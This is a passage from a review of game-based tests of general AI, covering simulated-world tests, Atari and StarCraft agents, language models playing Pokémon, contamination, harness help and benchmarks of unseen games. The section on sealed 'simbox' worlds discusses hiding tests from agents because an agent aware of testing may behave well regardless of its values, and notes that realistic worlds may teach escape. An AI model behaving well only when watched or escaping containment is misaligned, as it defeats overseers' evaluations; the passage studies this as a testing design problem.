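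When Universe came out, Clark also described access to many rich environments as the new key resource for AI research in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI. But Universe had far more tasks than its agents could learn, so a shortage of tasks cannot explain its failure. Language models are a more serious objection to the bottleneck argument. GPT-3 acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting text, which nobody had designed as a training ground for general intelligence. As a result, some people who had found the argument convincing gave it less weight.

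### Levels in a virtual world

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent shares with people and other agents. ("Tong" is Chinese for "general".) It divides ability into vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, each with five levels. Each task requires changing the world from one state to another, such as filling an empty cup. Software can generate an unlimited number of tasks by varying the objects, rooms and people.

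Peng and colleagues based the levels on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the way AI has developed. Each ability has its own scale, so an agent can score high on language and low on movement, the opposite of a baby's pattern. An agent's level on each scale is the level of the hardest task it completes. This scoring is valid only if agents that pass level 4 can also pass level 2, which is true of most children but may not be of machines.

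A sixth scale covers values, from physical survival to the good of a group. To measure these, the examiners give the agent no goal and watch what it does. If the agent moves a cup away from the edge of a table without being asked, Peng and colleagues would take this as a sign that it values safety. But the agent might just prefer tidy tables, so examiners would need scenes in which the safe action makes a mess to tell the difference.

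### A job as the test

The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which has no earlier stages, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

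Ng argued that developers end up tuning their models to any published set of tasks, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set measures only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge who can choose any job avoids both problems. However, an AI might pass as a call-centre operator and fail as a bookkeeper, so showing that it is general would take many judges and many jobs. The results would also be hard to compare, because each AI could be given different work. If the calls are real, the AI's mistakes also affect real customers.

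### Testing in sealed worlds

Mikolov and colleagues saw simulation mainly as a simpler place to learn, while Jacob Cannell wanted it for safety. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he argued that testing a powerful AI for the first time in the real world would be deeply unwise, and pointed out that engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation. He proposed using sealed simulated worlds to test both capability and alignment. He defined alignment as how far an agent steers the world in the direction others would want.

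Testing would begin with small societies of agents and progress to large worlds whose inhabitants are about as capable as people. In one possible final test, an agent that has won supreme power must choose whether to sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life or rule forever without them. Human judges score its behaviour, but the agents never learn the scores.

The agents must not know they are being tested, because an agent that knows has a reason to behave well whatever its values. Cannell therefore wanted worlds with little technology, or with magic in its place, whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer simulation. He also wanted to avoid religions with a final judgement, since believers would have the same reason to behave well. These conditions exclude language models trained on internet text, which is full of discussion of simulations and AI tests. A more realistic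 world makes a better test but may also teach the agent more about how to escape.

### What the order assumes

A sequence of ability tests usually rests on the assumption that an agent must be able to pass an earlier stage to pass a later one. If this is true, examiners can save money by dropping an agent at its first failure, but otherwise they will reject agents that could have done the job. For example, many good accountants are bad at *StarCraft*, so employers wouldn't test them on it before hiring them.

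Even if the assumption holds, an agent that passes one stage may fail the next. Every surgeon passed school biology, but most people who pass it could not perform an operation. A perfect score on games could therefore be necessary for AGI and still be a poor measure of how close an agent is to it.

Stages that limit harm depend instead on the assumption that an agent that behaves well in a closed environment will also behave well outside it. They do not require games to be a prerequisite for anything. Their order should follow how much damage an agent could do, so an agent that passes every test of ability may need more time in a closed environment than one that fails them all.

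## Experiments on well-known games, from Atari to Pokémon

Most plans for testing agents in stages begin with games, and well-known games also have the longest record of experiments. Until about 2020, researchers usually trained a new neural network on each game by trial and error. Since 2025, they have given much of their attention to language models, whose training data often includes text about the games they are tested on.

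### Atari and StarCraft

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a learning method called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 games in the Arcade Learning Environment. DQN's neural network takes the last four screens as input and estimates how much reward each joystick action will eventually bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and corrects its estimates using the rewards that follow. DQN used the same design and settings on every game and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

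It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, and random actions almost never produce that sequence. To handle such games, DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) used extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusted how much it explored as training progressed. It scored above the human reference on all 57 games in the standard set.

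Even so, Agent57 was not a general agent. The researchers used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each. The network that had mastered *Pong* could not play *Boxing*. For this reason, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. It gives the example of DreamerV3, a later method that handles more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings but still learns each task separately.

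These agents also needed far more play than a person does. DQN practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human tester practised for about two hours. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or roughly 40 years of play, to pass the human reference score on *Skiing*, the game where it took longest to do so.

DeepMind's *StarCraft II* agent, AlphaStar, had even more practice. DeepMind reported that each of the agents behind its first wins against professionals played the equivalent of up to 200 years in 14 days of training. A professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would have a little over four years of continuous play, so an AlphaStar agent could have nearly fifty times as much. That version could play only one of the game's three races, on one map. A later version placed above 99.8% of ranked human players with all three races, but used a separately trained network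 for each. By Chollet's measure, so much practice makes these results much less impressive than the level of play suggests.

### The Pokémon runs

A language model can attempt many games without being retrained for each, so the main objection to Agent57 does not apply to it. The best-known attempts use the *Pokémon* role-playing games for Nintendo's handheld consoles. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures, wins badges from gym leaders and finally beats a series of champions. A person takes about 25 hours to do all this. At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot, often with some text about the state of the game, and the model chooses which buttons to press. A full run is too long for a model to read at once, so it also keeps notes or summarises what has happened.

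David Hershey of Anthropic started a public livestream of Claude playing *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period (*Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*). Other developers built similar projects for Gemini and GPT models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists several early runs, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) describes how later Claude models played *Red*. The *Crystal* result in the table comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, and the *FireRed* result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

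| Model | Game | How far it got | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Red* | Three of eight badges | Over 200,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Blue* | Finished twice | 816 hours, then 406 |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | Finished, with all 16 badges | At least twice as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got four badges |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | Victory Road, the last cave | About 200,000 steps |
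| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Red* | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there, then months without finishing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Finished in May 2026 | Not comparable, because a step could include more button presses |
| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Finished | Not published |

In Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps in one office building because it needed a key card on the floor and often failed to notice it. When it did notice the card, it usually mistook it for an irrelevant character. A mansion with switches and moving barriers then took 112,000 steps because Claude kept writing down wrong conclusions about which switch did what. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first of these puzzles by pushing a boulder onto every available tile, but could not get through the rest. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished.

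Language models have since finished other kinds of games. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 24 hours at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

Karten and colleagues compared agents with people on the opening part of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. An average player took 1 hour 22 minutes and a top speedrunner 18 minutes. The researchers' own best agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. In a 2025 contest they organised on the same route, six of 22 teams reached the end. The fastest agent that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. The winning team used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them by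 trial and error. Its agent finished in 40 minutes, but it had trained on the route, so it is closer to a specialist like DQN than to a model that plays the game for the first time.

### Tests with more than one game

A single *Pokémon* run can take weeks, and few people repeat one often enough to measure how much luck affects the result. Several benchmarks use shorter tasks and more games. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six popular games, including platform games, puzzles and a story-based game. Its harness has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that researchers can switch on and off. If an agent plays much better once a module describes the screen in words, for example, its main problem was probably reading the screen. The games remained difficult, but their scores distinguished the models well. The models' weaknesses included reading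 the game state from images, reasoning about space and time, and using a long history.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Pac-Man*, *Minesweeper* and *Wordle*. The harness pauses the game while the model chooses an action, and a program reads the result from the game's internal data. Each agent has 100 actions per task. If it loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions.

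| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Novice human | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 40.6% |

The human scores come from just two postgraduate students, one of whom had practised beforehand. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do considerably better. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times with two smaller models, and average progress typically varied by about one percentage point. Luck could therefore explain the small gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2, but not the gap between the models and the novice.

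The agents performed unevenly across games, which a single average doesn't show. They did best on puzzles with clear symbols and on games that call for quick reactions, and worst on simple timing tasks, such as stacking moving blocks, and on open-ended games, such as running a shop. A person would probably find stacking blocks easier than *Minesweeper*.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, which require no vision and can take people more than 30 hours each. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and types a command, up to 500 times per game. It sees the full history of the session and can return to any earlier point, but has no other tools. The score is the share of essential puzzles and events it completes. GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, with 37.8%, and reached 70% when the researchers added the official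 hint booklets to its input. They did not test people under the same conditions, so the benchmark has no human score.

In head-to-head play, the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025 as a public platform where models play each other, starting with chess. Every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, and anyone can inspect the harness. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final of the opening exhibition, a knockout tournament that did not count towards the ranking.

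This kind of ranking is unlikely to saturate, because even two very strong players can beat each other. But it only compares models with other models, so a model could come first and still play badly by human standards. Google acknowledged that specialised chess engines would beat every language model taking part. The language models are far more versatile than the engines but much weaker at chess, which is the reverse of the situation with Agent57.

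### Knowledge from training data

The clearest evidence of contamination in these runs comes from an attempt to reproduce the *FireRed* result. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), the blogger qingze gave Claude Fable 5 only screenshots and its own notes and summaries, and told it not to rely on what it remembered about *Pokémon*. The model won its first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of about $65. But at decision 78, 141 decisions before the game first mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel, the model had already noted that it would have to collect the parcel and where to find it. Its notes also used the English names of towns and characters, although the screen text was in Chinese.

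qingze then ran the same model in the same harness on a Chinese version of *Crystal*, a game whose details the model seemed to know less well. It worked out correctly that the player can only jump down ledges, but after 763 decisions and several restarts it still had not crossed the first stretch of countryside. This suggests that its success in *FireRed* owed much to memory. With one run of each game, though, bad luck or a harder opening area could also explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro's victory in *Crystal* shows that a language model can finish that game, given more help.

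Knowledge of the game can also mislead an agent. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost time in *Blue* because it treated an item called Tea as necessary, though players need it only in the later remakes. This knowledge is also incomplete. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, models can recall the plot and the rough location of important items, but seem to have almost no knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles. The *TextQuests* scores also suggest incomplete recall, since a model that had memorised full solutions to games from the 1980s would not have gained 32 percentage points from a booklet of hints.

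Karten and colleagues argue that turning such knowledge into thousands of suitable actions is itself a demanding test. That is a fair defence of *Pokémon* as a test of carrying out a long plan, but not as a test of working out an unfamiliar world. Even in procedurally generated games such as *NetHack* and *Minecraft*, an agent may already know the rules.

### Help from the harness

Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, while Claude was still stuck in *Pokémon Red* with three badges. Much of this difference came from the harness. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, Gemini received a text map of its surroundings. It could also call on specialised helpers to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) warned viewers against treating the run as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and information. Gemini later finished *Blue*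 without the map or the ready-made helpers, although it could still write its own programs to plan routes.

Karten and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the harness by running five models in one harness on the *Emerald* route. The models' times differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2 hours 24 minutes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. But with no harness, the leading models made practically no progress. General programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, also did poorly with the same kinds of models, because the agents lost track of where they were in the game.

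Comparisons within one project have a similar problem. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* calls Hershey's livestream the best test of progress in the underlying models, because its harness gives less help than most. But that harness has changed too. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for enlarging parts of the screen and storing screenshots, and allowed longer sequences of button presses. He had already removed other aids, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's decisions. Nobody has run the older models in the newest version, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The enlarging tool probably mattered little, since Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches without it.

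Fable 5's run used the least help of any in the table. Anthropic states that the model had no map, navigation aid or information beyond the screenshots, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with such aids. Anthropic did not publish the harness or the number of attempts. The replication supports the claim for the first badge only.

Jev, a decision-making system that is not a language model, finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week in September 2026. It picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck, according to Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Jev could do alone.

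### Time to think

*Pokémon* mostly pauses until the player acts, so a model is penalized little for responding slowly. Gemini's second run through *Blue* took 36,801 actions in 406 hours, or about 40 seconds per action. The first run took almost three times as many actions but only twice as many hours. Comparing these times with a person's 25 hours is therefore misleading, because they depend on the speed of the computers as well as the quality of the decisions. Counting actions avoids this problem, but an action may be a single button press in one project and a whole sequence of presses in another.

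In the *Emerald* contest, the game kept running while the agents thought. The team that used the fewest actions took 649, compared with the winner's 1,608, but finished fifth by time. Which of the two did better depends on what the test is meant to measure. For the separate contest in *Pokémon* battles, Karten and colleagues found that the usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for language models, so they added a version with almost unlimited time.

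The pause in *GameWorld* removes the problem of speed, but it also makes a game such as *Flappy Bird* much less like the one people play. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran two models in a version without pauses. The larger model took 6.2 seconds per step and completed 17.1% of the tasks, while the smaller one took 2.4 seconds and completed 15.6%. Both scores were slightly higher than in the paused version, but the game also ran for longer over the same 100 actions, so the increase does not mean that time pressure helped. The smaller model's speed did not make up for its weaker decisions, but the experiment does not show how much either model lost by being slow.

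### Persistence over thousands of steps

Well-known games are poor tests of whether an agent can learn something new, but they do show whether it can pursue a goal over thousands of steps, keep useful notes and recover from its own mistakes. Prior knowledge and a helpful harness usually make a game easier, so failure can be more informative than success. In the text adventure *Wishbringer*, most models could not get back down a cliff they had just climbed, even though the directions they needed to reverse were still in their context. Phan and colleagues also found that models became more likely to repeat old actions as the history grew.

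Notes from different Claude models suggest that this ability has improved. qingze cites Anthropic's account of an early model that had written 31 files after 14,000 steps and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, three badges and a list of lessons from its failures. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 on *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game. Being able to keep notes in files improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

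It can still be hard to tell why an agent got stuck. Opus 4.6's trouble in Victory Road seemed to come from poor vision, but one viewer, in a comment on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, recalled that the model had often noticed the switches and dismissed them as decoration. The viewer also recalled that it had once written down what a switch looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files.

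## Experiments on games the agent has not seen

When a language model does well at *Pokémon*, it is hard to tell how much it worked out and how much it remembered. Testing on an unfamiliar game reduces this problem, but games can be unfamiliar in different ways. The agent's developers may not have seen the game, the model's training data may not mention it, or the agent may never have practised on it. The table lists the main ways to make a game new.

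| Method | What it prevents | What can still help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise a known game | Recall of familiar positions | Recognising the game underneath |
| Reveal the rules just before play | Developers writing code for that game | Training data about the same or similar games |
| Have a model invent games | Recall of published games | Resemblance to known games |
| Rebuild popular games | Recall of exact levels and controls | Knowledge of the original |
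| Choose an obscure game | Recall of detailed guides | The little that people have written about it |
| Use games newer than the model | Any recall of the game itself | Knowledge of older games of the same kind |

### Disguised games

Suppose two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

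```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with disguises like this one. Each model played 100 games of every version against an opponent that never made a mistake. A model that had only memorised good moves on the usual board should play worse when the game is disguised, while one that reasons from the rules should not. Play got worse in some cases, but the declines followed no common pattern across models and disguises. The test is limited because a model that recognises tic-tac-toe can translate the position back to the usual board and use what it already knows. Some models named the game in summaries of their reasoning, and others may have recognised it without naming it.

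### Rules that arrive just before play

In General Game Playing, a framework from the Stanford Logic Group, a program receives the rules of a game only when play is about to start. Its developers therefore cannot build in openings or tactics for that game. The rules come in Game Description Language (GDL), a formal language based on logic. Part of tic-tac-toe might look like this:

```
(role x)
(role o)
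(init (cell 1 1 blank))
(init (control x))

(<= (legal ?p (mark ?r ?c))
    (true (control ?p))
    (true (cell ?r ?c blank)))

(<= (next (cell ?r ?c ?p))
    (does ?p (mark ?r ?c)))

(<= (goal ?p 100)
    (role ?p)
    (true (cell ?r 1 ?p))
    (true (cell ?r 2 ?p))
    (true (cell ?r 3 ?p)))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, and the arrow means "if". The first four lines name the players, leave the top left cell blank and give X the first move. The next rule lets a player mark a blank cell on their turn. The last two rules put the player's symbol in the marked cell and award 100 points for a full row. The complete game needs more rules, including one that keeps marked cells marked, because GDL treats anything that does not follow from the rules as false.

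A conventional program can use a game's rules, written in Game Description Language (GDL), to calculate the exact result of any move. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether language models can do the same without running code. They gave four models the GDL rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a simulator's output exactly.

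| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Small errors add up over several moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each move right, it would get five in a row right about 80% of the time, not far above its actual 73.4%.

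The researchers then repeated the five-move task with different names for the pieces and actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.4% to 64.3% when the new names were random strings, and to 52.3% when they were ordinary but irrelevant words such as "chair". Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini's result with random strings. But GPT-OSS fell from 38.9% to 8.3% or less with every kind of renaming, which suggests that much of its success depended on familiar words.

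Models also added rules that a game's description did not include. The description of the game *farmers* leaves out two rules that common sense would suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked about mistakes in the description, but during the test the models applied the missing rules anyway. Adding rules could help when a person explains a game badly, but it is an error when the task is to follow the rules as given.

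These tasks measure whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules, which is necessary for playing well but does not require any strategy.

### Unseen arcade games

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) applied the same idea to simple arcade games that the agents' designers had not seen. Its games are written in the Video Game Description Language, in which a short text specifies the objects, what happens when they touch and how the game ends. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), Julian Togelius of New York University described the competition and argued that an AI that could play almost any video game, and create a wide variety of them, would be intelligent by any reasonable standard.

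*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the framework for language models. At each step, the model receives a map made of text characters, the rules in plain English, the available actions and advice on strategy, then picks one action. By default it has no memory of earlier steps, so it cannot tell when it is repeating a failed move. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of history cost more and did not raise win rates in most games.

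GPT-4o-mini, a small model, played all 118 games and won 10.27% of the time. The researchers then used six games to compare several models with agents that use search and agents that learn by trial and error. The table gives win rates on five of those games.

| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 72% |
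| OLETS (search) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 76% |
| PPO (trial and error) | 64% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

The search agent could try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, while the language models had to predict the results themselves. Even so, o3-mini won more often than the search agent at *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle. The language models often misread the map, for example by mixing up rows and columns. When the player's character picks up a key, the map shows the character with a new symbol, and one Gemini model responded as if the character had disappeared.

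Newer models would probably do much better, since o3-mini won far more often than GPT-4o-mini. The games are less new to a language model than they were to the competition's original entrants, because many are versions of classics such as *Pac-Man* and the framework has been public for years. The prompt explains the rules, so the low scores mainly reflect weak spatial reasoning and planning rather than a failure to discover how a game works.

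### Games that a model invents

Human designers can write only a limited number of new games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code of 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. In one game, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13. They may not claim a square next to any claimed square, and a player who cannot move loses.

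Each game also needed an opponent, so the researchers trained a neural network on each one by having it play copies of itself for a million steps. During a match, the opponent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations and picks the move with the best results. To make sure the opponent was beatable, the researchers kept a game only if one saved version of the network beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the losing version as the opponent. After this and other checks, 126 games remained in the benchmark, gg-bench.

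The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. They played each game 30 times. Four models without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their games, while the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31%, 33% and 36%. Very few losses came from illegal moves, so the models lost mostly because they chose poor legal moves.

The opponent had practised for a million steps and the language model had only read the rules, so these win rates do not compare players with equal experience. The filtering also changed the mix of games. Games about numbers rose from 20% to 37% and combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because number games are easier to program correctly. A model may also find it easier to play games it invented itself. Coming first does not prove that o1 had this advantage, since its lead is within the margin of error, but a benchmark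 with games from several inventors would be fairer.

### Writing a simulator and searching it

A language model that can program can write code to track the state of a game instead of tracking it directly. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues gave a model a game's rules and some records of play, and had it write a program that simulates the game. Monte Carlo tree search then used this program to choose moves. A typical prompt, from *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), gives the model a description of the game and asks for Python functions, including one that returns the starting position.

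*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that this combination played a set of newly invented board games better than a language model that chose its moves directly. It reports the same advantage on tic-tac-toe and *Connect Four*. One likely reason is that a correct program makes no errors however many moves it simulates, while the models in the GDL study became less reliable with every move.

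However, the program has to be right about the parts of the game that matter. Lehrach and colleagues checked their simulators by comparing predictions with what happened in random play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports that a simulator can pass this check and still lead to bad play. If a rule applies in only one position in a thousand but decides who wins, a simulator without that rule would be 99.9% accurate on random positions. A search that relied on this simulator could still choose losing moves.

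Whether this counts as general ability depends on whether the agent is taken to be the search algorithm or the whole system. The search algorithm chooses the moves, but it needs a simulator of the game to do so. The system writes that simulator itself after reading the rules, so its developers have not prepared it for the particular game.

### The AI GameStore

The theoretical case for games that people make for people led Ying and colleagues to build AI GameStore, which turns popular games into tests. The first experiment, from February 2026, went as follows:

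1. The researchers took the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 chart entries. They added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. Since a hit can appear in several countries' charts, the number of different games was probably much smaller.
2. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each game was playable within minutes, could run in a browser, had a measurable score and needed little specialised knowledge. This left 100 games.
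3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests looked for bugs, and then a person played the game and asked for changes until it worked well. The process took about 30 minutes per game.
4. The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten random games for 120 seconds per game. That is only about 11 people per game.
5. Seven models played every game three times. The game paused after each second, and the model saw recent screenshots, the game's description and its own notes. It then chose actions for the next second, in steps of a fifth of a second.
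6. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the median human score, raised anything below 1 to 1, lowered anything above 10,000 to 10,000, and took the geometric mean.

For example, an agent that scored 0%, 20% and 50% of the human median on three games would get 10%, the cube root of 1 × 20 × 50, instead of the zero an unadjusted geometric mean would give.

The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.5% of the human median, but the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games and 10% to 30% on most of the others. The average therefore depends heavily on the chosen minimum score. If 35% of a model's scores were zero, a minimum of 0.1 instead of 1 would cut its average by more than half.

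The models had as much game time as people but took 12 to 18 times as long to finish, because the games paused while they reasoned. They did about as badly on games that need little timing, so slow reactions do not explain their low scores. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured water, for example, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, although the game never allowed it. People made this mistake too, but soon stopped.

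The experiment gives weaker evidence about these abilities than about quick visual play. Hidden rules are the main difficulty in only three of the games, and memory is the main difficulty in none. Two minutes is also too short to test learning over hours. The games are not entirely new to people either, since they may well have played the originals. When 25 people compared ten of the remakes with the originals, they rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 86 out of 100. Ying and colleagues had two students invent new variants of 30 games, which would reduce the benefit of having played the originals, but did not use these variants in the experiment.

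They keep 90 of the 100 games private and have reported one later run, on the ten public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% in the Claude Code harness, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the original harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. It could also be luck, because there were only ten games and the margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 2% to 17%. Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, so neither result shows what the best models of December 2026 could do.

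### The Togelius test

Ten years after his case for video games, Togelius still considers the problem of general video game playing unsolved. In 2026, he and his colleagues went through the three main approaches, as NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* explains:

- Besides needing far more practice than people, agents that learn by trial and error can become useless after a change of colours or positions on the screen.
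- Search agents cope with new games but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games do not provide.
- Language models learn mostly from text and have seen few sequences of game states and actions. Their successes at well-known games often depend on the harness.

They make an exception for programming, which they see as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback. They think models are good at it because the models have trained on so much code.

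They propose a much harder test than any in this section. An AI would have to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about the time a person needs, which might be tens of hours per game for a skilled player. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their view that the field is "nowhere near solving" this challenge. They also wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. In an interview after updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck" (NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*).

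The blogger vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that beats *Gambonanza*, a game on Steam, on its own and without prior knowledge. He beat it himself in about two hours.

The full test would be hard to run fairly. Popular games have many guides, and a model would probably have trained on them unless the games were newer than its training data. Some popular games have no clear way to win. "Playing time" could mean either time in the game or real time, which differed by a factor of more than ten in the AI GameStore experiment.

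### Learning an obscure board game

The claim that models cannot learn an unfamiliar game soon became outdated. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this ability with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Agents receive the rulebook, play the opening part of the game repeatedly and keep notes. Only the last few attempts count towards the score, which is the number of objectives completed out of 21.

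Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that, at first, practice made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored far below an expert's 20 objectives throughout. Players choose a deck of cards before each attempt, and a weak deck may allow only half the score of a strong one. The agents tried few different decks, even though they could use most of their attempts to experiment. A guide with an expert's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

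By September, scores had jumped with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally as high as the best. The human results come from 13 people with varying experience, who had up to ten attempts each. Astra's jump involved one card that lets players bypass much of the game's strategy. The best human player had also used this card. Epoch AI then banned it so that the test would measure more than whether a player finds one trick.

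An agent can score highly by playing well from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning separately. It compares agents given eight practice attempts before two scored ones with agents given only the two scored attempts. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three more.

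These results contradict the prediction of almost certain failure, at least for a text-based game with a rulebook. They also show that a language model can use its own notes to improve, something Togelius and his colleagues had seen as a major weakness of such models. Newer models have also made large gains on the unfamiliar games of *ARC-AGI-3*, which come with no explanation of the rules.

But *Earthborne Rangers* is one game, and Epoch AI built a digital version of it with tools for looking up cards and, for models with weak vision, finding paths. The agents did not have to read a moving screen or react in time. The test that Togelius and his colleagues proposed requires agents to do both across a hundred commercial games, without a special interface for each.

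## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. Most other tests on new games explain the rules, and *Earthborne Rangers* comes with a rulebook. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, designed it around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The foundation's own studio made 135 small games for it.

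### The games

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow thinking carries no penalty. At launch, the instructions for language models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explained only how to reply.

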